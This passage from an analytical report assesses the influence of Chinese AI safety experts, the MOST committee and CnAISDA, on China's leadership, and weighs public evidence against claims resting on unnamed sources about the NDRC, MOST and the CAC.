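Most of this evidence, however, is about individual members rather than the committee. Zhou tests models because he runs a large laboratory, and Zeng briefed the United Nations as a well-known scientist. MOST may have chosen them for the committee because they were already prominent. If so, we can infer little from their later success about what the committee added.

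Singer and colleagues make the most direct argument that these experts have reached China's top leaders. They think the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership's thinking. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The timing is consistent with their view, but the Party had already called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and monitoring and emergency response are standard tools of Chinese administration. Even if Singer and colleagues are right, the influence would be that of a wider group that includes Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, neither of whom was a founding member of the committee.

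Several claims on both sides also rest on what unnamed people have told researchers:

| Claim | What rests on unnamed sources | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The NDRC coordinates AI policy | The coordinating role and the working group that Sheehan has heard about | Its second place among signatories and its lead on the AI+ plan |
| MOST has become mainly an adviser to the leadership | The comparison with the White House science office | Its role as the Party commission's office |
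| CnAISDA comes under the NDRC | The line of authority, and the earlier competition to own the body | An NDRC official's statement that the government backs it |

The private claims agree with the public evidence, so they are probably broadly right. They matter most for the argument that MOST, the committee's ministry, has lost influence to the NDRC. If the NDRC's coordinating role turned out to be weak, MOST would look less marginal, but the CAC would still write most of the binding rules and He Lifeng would still lead the talks.
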